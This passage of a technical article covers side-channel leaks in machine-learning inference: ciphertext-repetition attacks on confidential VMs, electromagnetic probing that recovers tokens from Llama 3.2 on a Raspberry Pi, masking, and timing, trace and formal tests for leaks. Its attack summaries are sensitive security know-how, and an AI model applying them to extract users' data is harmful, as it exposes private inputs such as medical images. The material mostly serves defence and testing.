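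The repairs recommended for inference code can also leak through encrypted memory. A conditional move that selects the old or new maximum hides the choice from an observer who sees only instructions and addresses. But if the program writes the result back to the same place in memory, an unchanged ciphertext reveals that the program kept the old maximum.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues used such repetitions in *CIPHERSTEAL* to recover images from neural networks. Suppose a layer's output buffer is filled with zeros. Writing a ReLU output of 0.7 changes the ciphertext, but writing 0 leaves it the same, so the host learns which neurons were inactive. The host doesn't need the model's weights, but it must first submit its own images and train a program to turn the observed repetitions into pictures.

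The team tested this on chest X-rays, using attackers who had only images of healthy patients. The network gave 78.1% of the recovered images the same diagnosis as the originals when the compiler Glow had turned it into a standalone program, and 68.8% when it ran in PyTorch. The attack fills gaps with plausible detail, so a convincing recovered X-ray can still show the wrong disease.

The software for tracing AMD's virtual machines did not work with the latest firmware, so the traces in this test came from a tool that recorded every write outside the encrypted machine. Another test, on a larger network, recorded only the last write to each memory page. When the attacker had images of half the diseases, about half of the recovered X-rays led to the same diagnosis as the originals, compared with about 7% for guessing among 14 diseases.

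Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Relocate-Vote*, misused an AMD command for moving memory pages to find out how often the same values occur in different places. This gave them information about tokens from a language model that used sparse inference, which skips inactive neurons.

The risk depends on the processor. Yuan and colleagues list AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and recent versions of SGX, and Arm's CCA as systems whose ciphertext repeats. The Intel and Arm systems normally prevent the host's software from reading protected memory, so an attacker would need equipment on the connection between the processor and its memory. On older AMD processors, the host can read the ciphertext directly. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) states that AMD introduced Ciphertext Hiding with its Zen 5 processors. The EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series predate Zen 5. A customer on the newer 9005 series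 should ask the cloud provider for proof that the feature is on.

Without this feature, a programmer must change the stored data on every write. AMD suggests placing a counter or random number beside each secret value, combining data with a new random number before storing it, or writing the result to a different address. Putting an 8-byte counter in each 16-byte block would double the memory a layer's results occupy, and the matrix routines would have to skip the counters. These methods suit a short cryptographic key better than millions of intermediate results.

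Yuan and colleagues suggest lighter changes, such as keeping more values in registers and filling unused memory with random numbers instead of zeros. Random filling prevents the host from comparing a new zero with an old one in the buffer, but the host could still recognise a ciphertext for zero from an earlier run. Merging ReLU with the layer before it reduced repetitions in programs from another compiler, TVM. But the zeros reappeared when the program rearranged its data, and 97% of recovered handwritten digits still led to the original answer. A processor that hides ciphertext from the host is therefore much better than a partly modified framework.

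### Power use and radio emissions

The power a chip uses during a calculation depends on how many of its circuits switch. In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei and colleagues measured the power use of a neural-network accelerator on a programmable chip and recovered images of handwritten digits. When the accelerator processed plain background, its inputs hardly changed and it used less power, so the measurements revealed the digit's outline. In the best case, a classifier recognised 89% of the recovered digits. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues later used electromagnetic emissions to attack Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices.

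In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to language models. They ran Llama 3.2 1B in llama.cpp on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. They placed a magnetic probe against the underside of the board, directly beneath the processor, and connected it to a laboratory oscilloscope. They did not test the attack from farther away.

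The attack targets the model's last layer, which calculates scores for the next token by multiplying the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by each of 128,256 rows of weights. The program runs the same instructions for every input, but the emissions depend on the hidden state. The team recorded 120,750 traces in which the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", then trained neural networks on most of them and kept the rest for testing.

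| Task | Result from one recording |
|---|---|
| Choose among the 50 trained words | 97.2% correct |
| Find a trained word in the whole vocabulary | 94.3% correct |
| Find an untrained word in the whole vocabulary | Among the top 5 guesses in 0.0% of cases, among the top 100 in 67.0% |
| Recover the secret word from a prompt | 88.7% correct |

The attack is very accurate for words in its training data but cannot yet read arbitrary text. The prompt result is also limited, because every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word. The researchers fixed the processor's speed at 1.5 GHz and used a signal from the program to find the start of each calculation. A real attacker would have to do without both. The researchers expect that pattern matching and better equipment could solve these problems, but they did not test this.

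An operator can prevent power attacks that run in software by restricting access to the processor's built-in energy meter, and AMD points out that SEV-SNP has a setting that restricts the host's access. The Hertzbleed attack demonstrated that a power difference can also become a timing difference when it makes the processor change its frequency. Keeping the frequency constant prevents this, but doesn't stop an attacker from measuring power with a probe.

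### Hiding a number in two random halves

Masking protects against someone who can measure the calculation itself. The program splits each secret number into two shares that each look random but add up to the secret, and it never handles the secret directly.

Suppose the program uses whole numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again at 0 after 255. To hide the number 5, it draws a random number, say 200, and calculates 5 − 200, which becomes 61. To multiply the secret by a public weight of 3, it multiplies each share separately:

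```
3 × 200 = 88      # 600 − 2 × 256
3 × 61  = 183
88 + 183 = 15     # 271 − 256
```

The result is 3 × 5, although the program never multiplied the 5. In general, for weights W, a secret x and a random mask r,

Wx = Wr + W(x − r).

A layer with public weights therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the last layer took 22.5 milliseconds per token, so masking would raise that to at least 45. Attention multiplies secret numbers together, and each product takes four multiplications instead of one, plus new random numbers to combine the results safely. ReLU and softmax are harder still, because the program can't tell from either share alone whether the secret is positive. It needs a special procedure to find out without adding the shares together.

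The whole calculation must also use fixed-size integers. Floating-point numbers have no uniform range from which to draw a mask, and rounding would prevent the shares from adding up exactly. llama.cpp stores many weights as integers but combines them with floating-point scale factors, so a developer would have to rewrite this arithmetic.

The last layer is also difficult to protect because it uses the same hidden state for all 128,256 rows. If the program kept one mask for all of them, an attacker could average many measurements of each share, estimate both shares and add them to recover the hidden state. The program should draw a new mask after every few rows. It must also avoid overwriting one share with the other in the same register, since the power this uses can depend on both.

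Alhalawani and colleagues suggest masking but did not build or test it. They also suggest shielding the device with metal and calculating the rows in random order, which needs much less arithmetic than masking but only makes the measurements harder to align. Their attack needed a probe against the circuit board, so a locked, shielded case is the practical choice today for a device in a clinic's waiting room. Chip makers could add masked arithmetic units so that each developer wouldn't have to rewrite the model's calculations.

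## Testing whether code leaks

Whether a fix works depends on the compiler and the processor, so a developer has to test the program that users will run. Few developers do this, even in cryptography. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) notes that over 60% of participants in the 2022 survey of cryptographic developers used no tool to look for timing leaks, and many blamed the tools' poor usability or maintenance. *ZeroLeak* (2023) reports that many security-critical libraries don't include such tests in their automated builds.

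### One function from start to finish

The 2019 sampling loop shows how testing works. The developer first marks the secret inputs, here the model's scores, and lists the public parameters, here the size of the vocabulary and the limit p. The next step is to run the function on several inputs with the same public parameters and compare the traces:

```
inputs = hand_picked_cases + random_cases
traces = [record(sampler, x) for x in inputs]
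leak   = any(t != traces[0] for t in traces)
```

Here `record` stands for a tool that logs every branch and memory address. The original loop runs a different number of times after "I went to the" than after "Once upon a", so the traces differ and the function fails the test.

The developer then looks for the line responsible, which is not always the line where the traces differ. Wichelmann and Pätschke (2022), in *Microwalk-CI*, explain this with a program much like the following:

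```
read(token)                  # the address depends on a secret
for i in range(n_words):     # the number of passes depends on a secret
    read(0)                  # always the same address
```

Both calls execute the same table access inside `read`. That access leaks the token in the first call, but in the loop it always reads the same entry, and the leak comes from the number of passes. Microwalk-CI merges the traces into a tree of function calls and reports the instruction where the traces diverge, so the developer knows to repair the loop instead of `read`. Trail of Bits' *constant time testing* recommends another tool for this step, Timecop, which marks secret data as uninitialised memory. A memory checker then reports every branch or address that depends on that data.

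After the repair, the developer compiles the program with the release settings and repeats the test. A language model can draft the repair, as *ZeroLeak* proposed, but the draft needs the same test as any other code.

The tests have to run on the release build and on every type of processor the team supports, because some of the activation functions that Spielman and colleagues surveyed were safe or leaky depending on the compiler settings or the processor. Some checks on compiled code are simple. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a device for cryptographic signatures, disassembles the 12 compiled files that handle the key and fails the build if any contains a division instruction. A team could do the same for its tokenizer and sampler.

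### Timing tests

The easiest test to set up measures how long a function takes. A popular tool for this is dudect, about 300 lines of C that Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede introduced in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017). It runs the function many times, choosing at random between one fixed secret input and a new random one. It then compares the two groups of timings, usually with Welch's t-test:

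t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where m is a group's average time, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. *FreeSBee* repeats the test with several fixed inputs because some reveal a leak sooner than others.

The number of runs determines how small a leak the test can find. If both groups have n runs and a standard deviation σ, a true difference d gives an expected t of 4.5 when

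n = 2 × (4.5σ / d)².

With noise of 50 microseconds and a difference of 1 microsecond, n is 2 × 225², or about 101,000 runs per group. With that many runs, t would exceed 4.5 only about half the time. For a 90% chance of finding the leak, the test needs about 167,000 runs per group. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), which tested new signature schemes, used about 100,000 runs per group by default.

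This many runs is manageable for a short cryptographic routine but not for a whole language model. If each run took 200 milliseconds, two groups of 101,000 runs would take more than 11 hours. Timing one function by itself is faster and usually less noisy. If the noise fell to 5 microseconds, about 1,000 runs per group would be enough to detect the same 1-microsecond difference.

A pass means only that the test found no leak at that precision. CRoCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, also points out that dudect would not detect that code takes different paths if those paths take exactly the same time. The repaired sampling loop might therefore pass even though the order of its writes still reveals how the model ranked the words.

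Averages can also hide rare slow runs. Suppose one input always takes 100 microseconds, while another takes 99 microseconds in 99 out of 100 runs and 199 in the remaining one. Both average 100, so more runs would not help a t-test detect the difference. Removing the slowest 1% of each group leaves averages of 100 and 99, which is why *Zirah* repeats its tests without the slowest calls. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would also find this leak. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) recommends using it alongside Welch's test when the difference may be in the tails.

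Timing tests can also raise false alarms. The t-test treats every measurement as independent, but if the processor slows down for a second, thousands of consecutive runs are slow for the same reason. Dunsche and colleagues re-examined an alarm from an earlier tool, RTLF, about the cryptographic library mbedTLS. Manual analysis of the code had found no leak, but the measurements were strongly correlated, which probably caused the alarm. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests of safe code have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

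With enough runs, however, a test will eventually detect a difference too small for anyone to exploit. Dunsche and colleagues' test therefore lets the developer choose the smallest leak that matters. They tried it on KyberSlash, a timing leak of about 20 clock cycles caused by division in an encryption scheme. The test reported the leak when the threshold was about one cycle, but not when the threshold was 100 nanoseconds, which some researchers consider the smallest exploitable difference. Their method also accounts for correlated measurements and uses a small trial to estimate how many runs the full test will need.

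The right threshold depends on the attacker. The newer timing tool tacet uses a threshold of 0.4 nanoseconds for an attacker on the same hardware. It can also report that a result is inconclusive, which is more useful than a pass from a test with too few runs.

A developer should also test a deliberately leaky function, as *Zirah* does with a comparison that stops at the first wrong byte. If the test doesn't detect that leak, a pass for the real code is weak evidence that the code doesn't leak.

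### Comparing traces

Trace comparison finds leaks that don't change the total running time. It also works without source code, which matters because inference software often relies on closed-source mathematical libraries. *MicroWalk* (2018), the predecessor of Microwalk-CI, tested closed-source cryptographic libraries from Intel and Microsoft and found at least one vulnerability in every elliptic-curve signature scheme in Intel's library.

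Wichelmann and Pätschke record a trace of each run's branches, memory allocations and memory accesses. They store each address as a position within its block of memory, so that two runs don't appear different just because the operating system placed the block elsewhere. The program passes if all the traces are identical. This result covers only the inputs tested and the events recorded, which exclude the timing of instructions whose duration depends on their operands, and speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed.

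Random inputs often miss rare branches. Schneider and colleagues recorded eight traces for each compiled cryptographic routine and acknowledge that they may have missed special cases. If 1% of inputs take a different branch, eight random inputs have only an 8% chance of including one. Llama 3.2's tokens of more than 32 bytes make up 0.0018% of the tokens in Wikipedia text, so a test with 100 random prompts of 50 tokens each has about a 9% chance of including one. Testers should therefore add unusual cases by hand, such as the longest tokens, repeated words, tied scores, "not a number" values and a nucleus that contains almost the whole vocabulary.

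If a program uses randomness, the tester has to compare the distributions of its traces over many seeds. Oblivious RAM, for example, reads different memory locations on every run, even for the same input, so a direct comparison of traces would always fail. Fixing the random seed, as Schneider and colleagues did for cryptographic code, does not solve this. With the same seed, two rows of the table are still in different places, so the traces differ even though an observer who doesn't know the seed learns nothing.

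### How many bits leak

When a developer finds several leaks, it helps to know which reveals the most. *Mutual information* measures how many bits an observer learns on average. Suppose a program handles eight equally likely diagnoses and takes a different branch for one of them. The leak is

⅛ × log₂ 8 + ⅞ × log₂(8/7) = 0.54 bits.

Without the trace, an observer needs 4.5 guesses on average to find the diagnosis. With it, they need about 3.6. The average falls by only about one guess, but a patient with the unusual diagnosis has no privacy, because the observer needs just one guess to find it. Wichelmann and Pätschke therefore also describe a worst-case measure, the smallest expected number of guesses across all traces, which is more relevant for medical data.

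Yuan, Liu and Wang (2022), in *CacheQL*, estimate the mutual information between a trace and a secret with a neural network trained to classify whether the two belong together. They measure how much each part of the program contributes by replacing individual records in the trace with a constant and seeing how the estimate changes. In a table-based version of AES, CacheQL found that all 128 bits of the key leaked, spread evenly across 16 table lookups. An earlier tool that added up the leaks separately had reported 413.6 bits for the same 128-bit key, because it counted the same information several times. CacheQL can also analyse randomised programs, and it reported zero leaked bits for AES protected by oblivious RAM.

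Code may leak even if the result is zero, because the network may have failed to learn. CacheQL reported 7.4 bits in one case where the correct answer was 8.0, and its developers describe it as a tool for finding bugs, not for verification. Any classifier may likewise miss information that a better one would recover, as happened with a simple classifier and the expert selections of a mixture-of-experts model.

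*Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate a leak when only running times are available. A neural network predicts the running time, but information about the secret can reach the prediction only through a limited number of yes-or-no values. For one Java application, predictions stopped improving at six values. Counting how many secrets produced each combination of these values gave a leak of 3.0 bits, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely secrets to one.

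### Formal verification

A proof can cover every input, including those that no one tested. Trail of Bits suggests tools such as ct-verif and SideTrail for code that needs high assurance. In a typical proof, the tool considers two copies of the program with the same public parameters but different secrets, and tries to prove that both always take the same branches and access the same addresses. A successful proof covers every rare token and unusual score, provided the tool's model of the program and processor is correct.

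The proof applies only to the version of the program that the tool analysed. ct-verif checks the compiler's intermediate code, so later stages of compilation can still add a leak. HACL* had verified source code, yet some compiled versions leaked. Newer tools such as Binsec/Rel analyse the compiled program instead.

Inference code is harder to verify than cryptographic code. If a loop stops when a floating-point error is small enough, the tool has to account for rounding to show that both copies of the program stop together. Even a successful proof may not rule out timing leaks, because processor makers don't guarantee that ordinary floating-point instructions always take the same time. Just-in-time compilers generate machine code while the program runs, often for a particular processor and input shape, so a proof about one version may not apply to the next. For closed GPU libraries, outsiders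 have neither the source code nor a complete description of how the hardware executes each instruction.

Large programs are also a problem for tools that reason about a program's possible behaviour. Yuan and colleagues tried four of these tools on Libjpeg, a common image decoder, and all four failed. CacheQL could analyse it after two to three hours of training. Formal verification is therefore most practical for small functions that many other parts of the program use, such as a conditional select, a table scan or an oblivious sort. The developer can test the rest by comparing traces, which tools such as Owl do for GPU code.

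### What testers have found in machine-learning code

Spielman and colleagues used Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, and gdb, a debugger, to survey activation functions. They found branches or memory accesses that depended on the data in 12 of 23 combinations of framework and function. Ten of the 12 were in TensorFlow Lite Micro, so the total is weak evidence about larger frameworks.

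In the thesis *Side Channel Analysis for AI Infrastructures*, Yuan (2024) attacked systems ranging from image and audio decoders to neural networks in protected hardware, and reported hundreds of new leak locations in them. Yuan also found that optimisations in the TVM and Glow compilers made leaks larger. Testers should therefore examine the compiled model even if the framework that produced it has already passed.

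The number of leaking locations can greatly exaggerate the number of separate bugs. Schneider and colleagues found 13,341 compiler-introduced leaks in cryptographic libraries, but many were duplicates. In one routine, the same few issues appeared more than 100 times per test. The team checked many of the reports by hand and found no false positives, which suggests that trace comparison is reliable when the program runs without randomness. No comparable false-positive rate exists for machine-learning frameworks.

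Language models can now suggest where to look for side channels. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to search for them on iPhones. One agent suggested measurements that an ordinary app might be able to make. Another checked each suggestion against Apple's documentation and the restrictions on apps, and a short experiment tested whether the measurement gave a useful signal.

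Of 80 suggested measurements, 39 passed. Thirty failed because their signals did not distinguish the events well enough, 10 because iOS did not allow them, and one because it was a duplicate. Using the accepted measurements, an app could identify which of 100 other apps was on the screen with 98.1% accuracy. Excluding previously known channels lowered the accuracy to 95.0%, and using only the amount of free disk space gave 93.1%. In a health-tracking app, the attack distinguished six actions, including turning on pregnancy tracking, with 97.1% accuracy.

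Xu and colleagues studied operating-system interfaces, but a similar approach could work for a tokenizer or sampler. An agent could read the code and propose pairs of inputs that should produce different traces, and a trace tool could check them. The check is essential because about half of the agents' suggestions on iOS failed. This approach could help test rare branches, which random inputs tend to miss, but finding no leaks this way does not show that the code is safe.

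### A checklist for reviewing inference code

Reviewers should also check what an observer can learn without reading individual addresses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) points out that a host can use ordinary monitoring tools to see how much memory a confidential virtual machine uses, and that anyone watching the network can see message lengths.

In each test below, the inputs must have the same public parameters. A reviewer can skip a row if no observer in the planned deployment could see the leak.

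| Stage | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Do branches or addresses depend on the pixels? | Compare traces of the compiled decoder on plain, detailed and damaged images |
| Tokenizer | Do lookups or merges depend on the text? | Compare traces for common, rare, repeated and very long words; with oblivious RAM, compare distributions over many seeds |
| Embedding table | Does the CPU read a row whose address depends on the token? | Check which device does the lookup; if it is the CPU, compare traces for different tokens |
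| Activation functions and pooling | Does the compiled code branch on the numbers? | Compare traces for negative, tied, very large and "not a number" values on each supported processor |
| Experts, early exits and sparse layers | Does the model skip different work for different inputs? | Log which neurons, experts and layers run, and check that the logs are identical |
| Sampler | Does the number of passes or the order of writes depend on the scores? | Compare traces for one very probable word and for evenly spread probabilities |
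| Detokenizer | Does the address or size of a read depend on the token? | Compare traces for the shortest and longest tokens |
| Shared caches and batches | Can one customer's request affect another's reply? | Send matching and new prompts from two accounts, then compare reply times, order, content and cached-token counts |
| Memory allocation | Does memory use depend on the input? | Record memory use from the host throughout each run |
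| Network | Do packet sizes, times or numbers depend on the words? | Record encrypted traffic at the user's end, including the prompt |
| Hardware | Do the values themselves affect running time or repeated ciphertext? | Run a timing test with fixed and random values, count subnormal numbers, and confirm that the processor hides ciphertext from the host |
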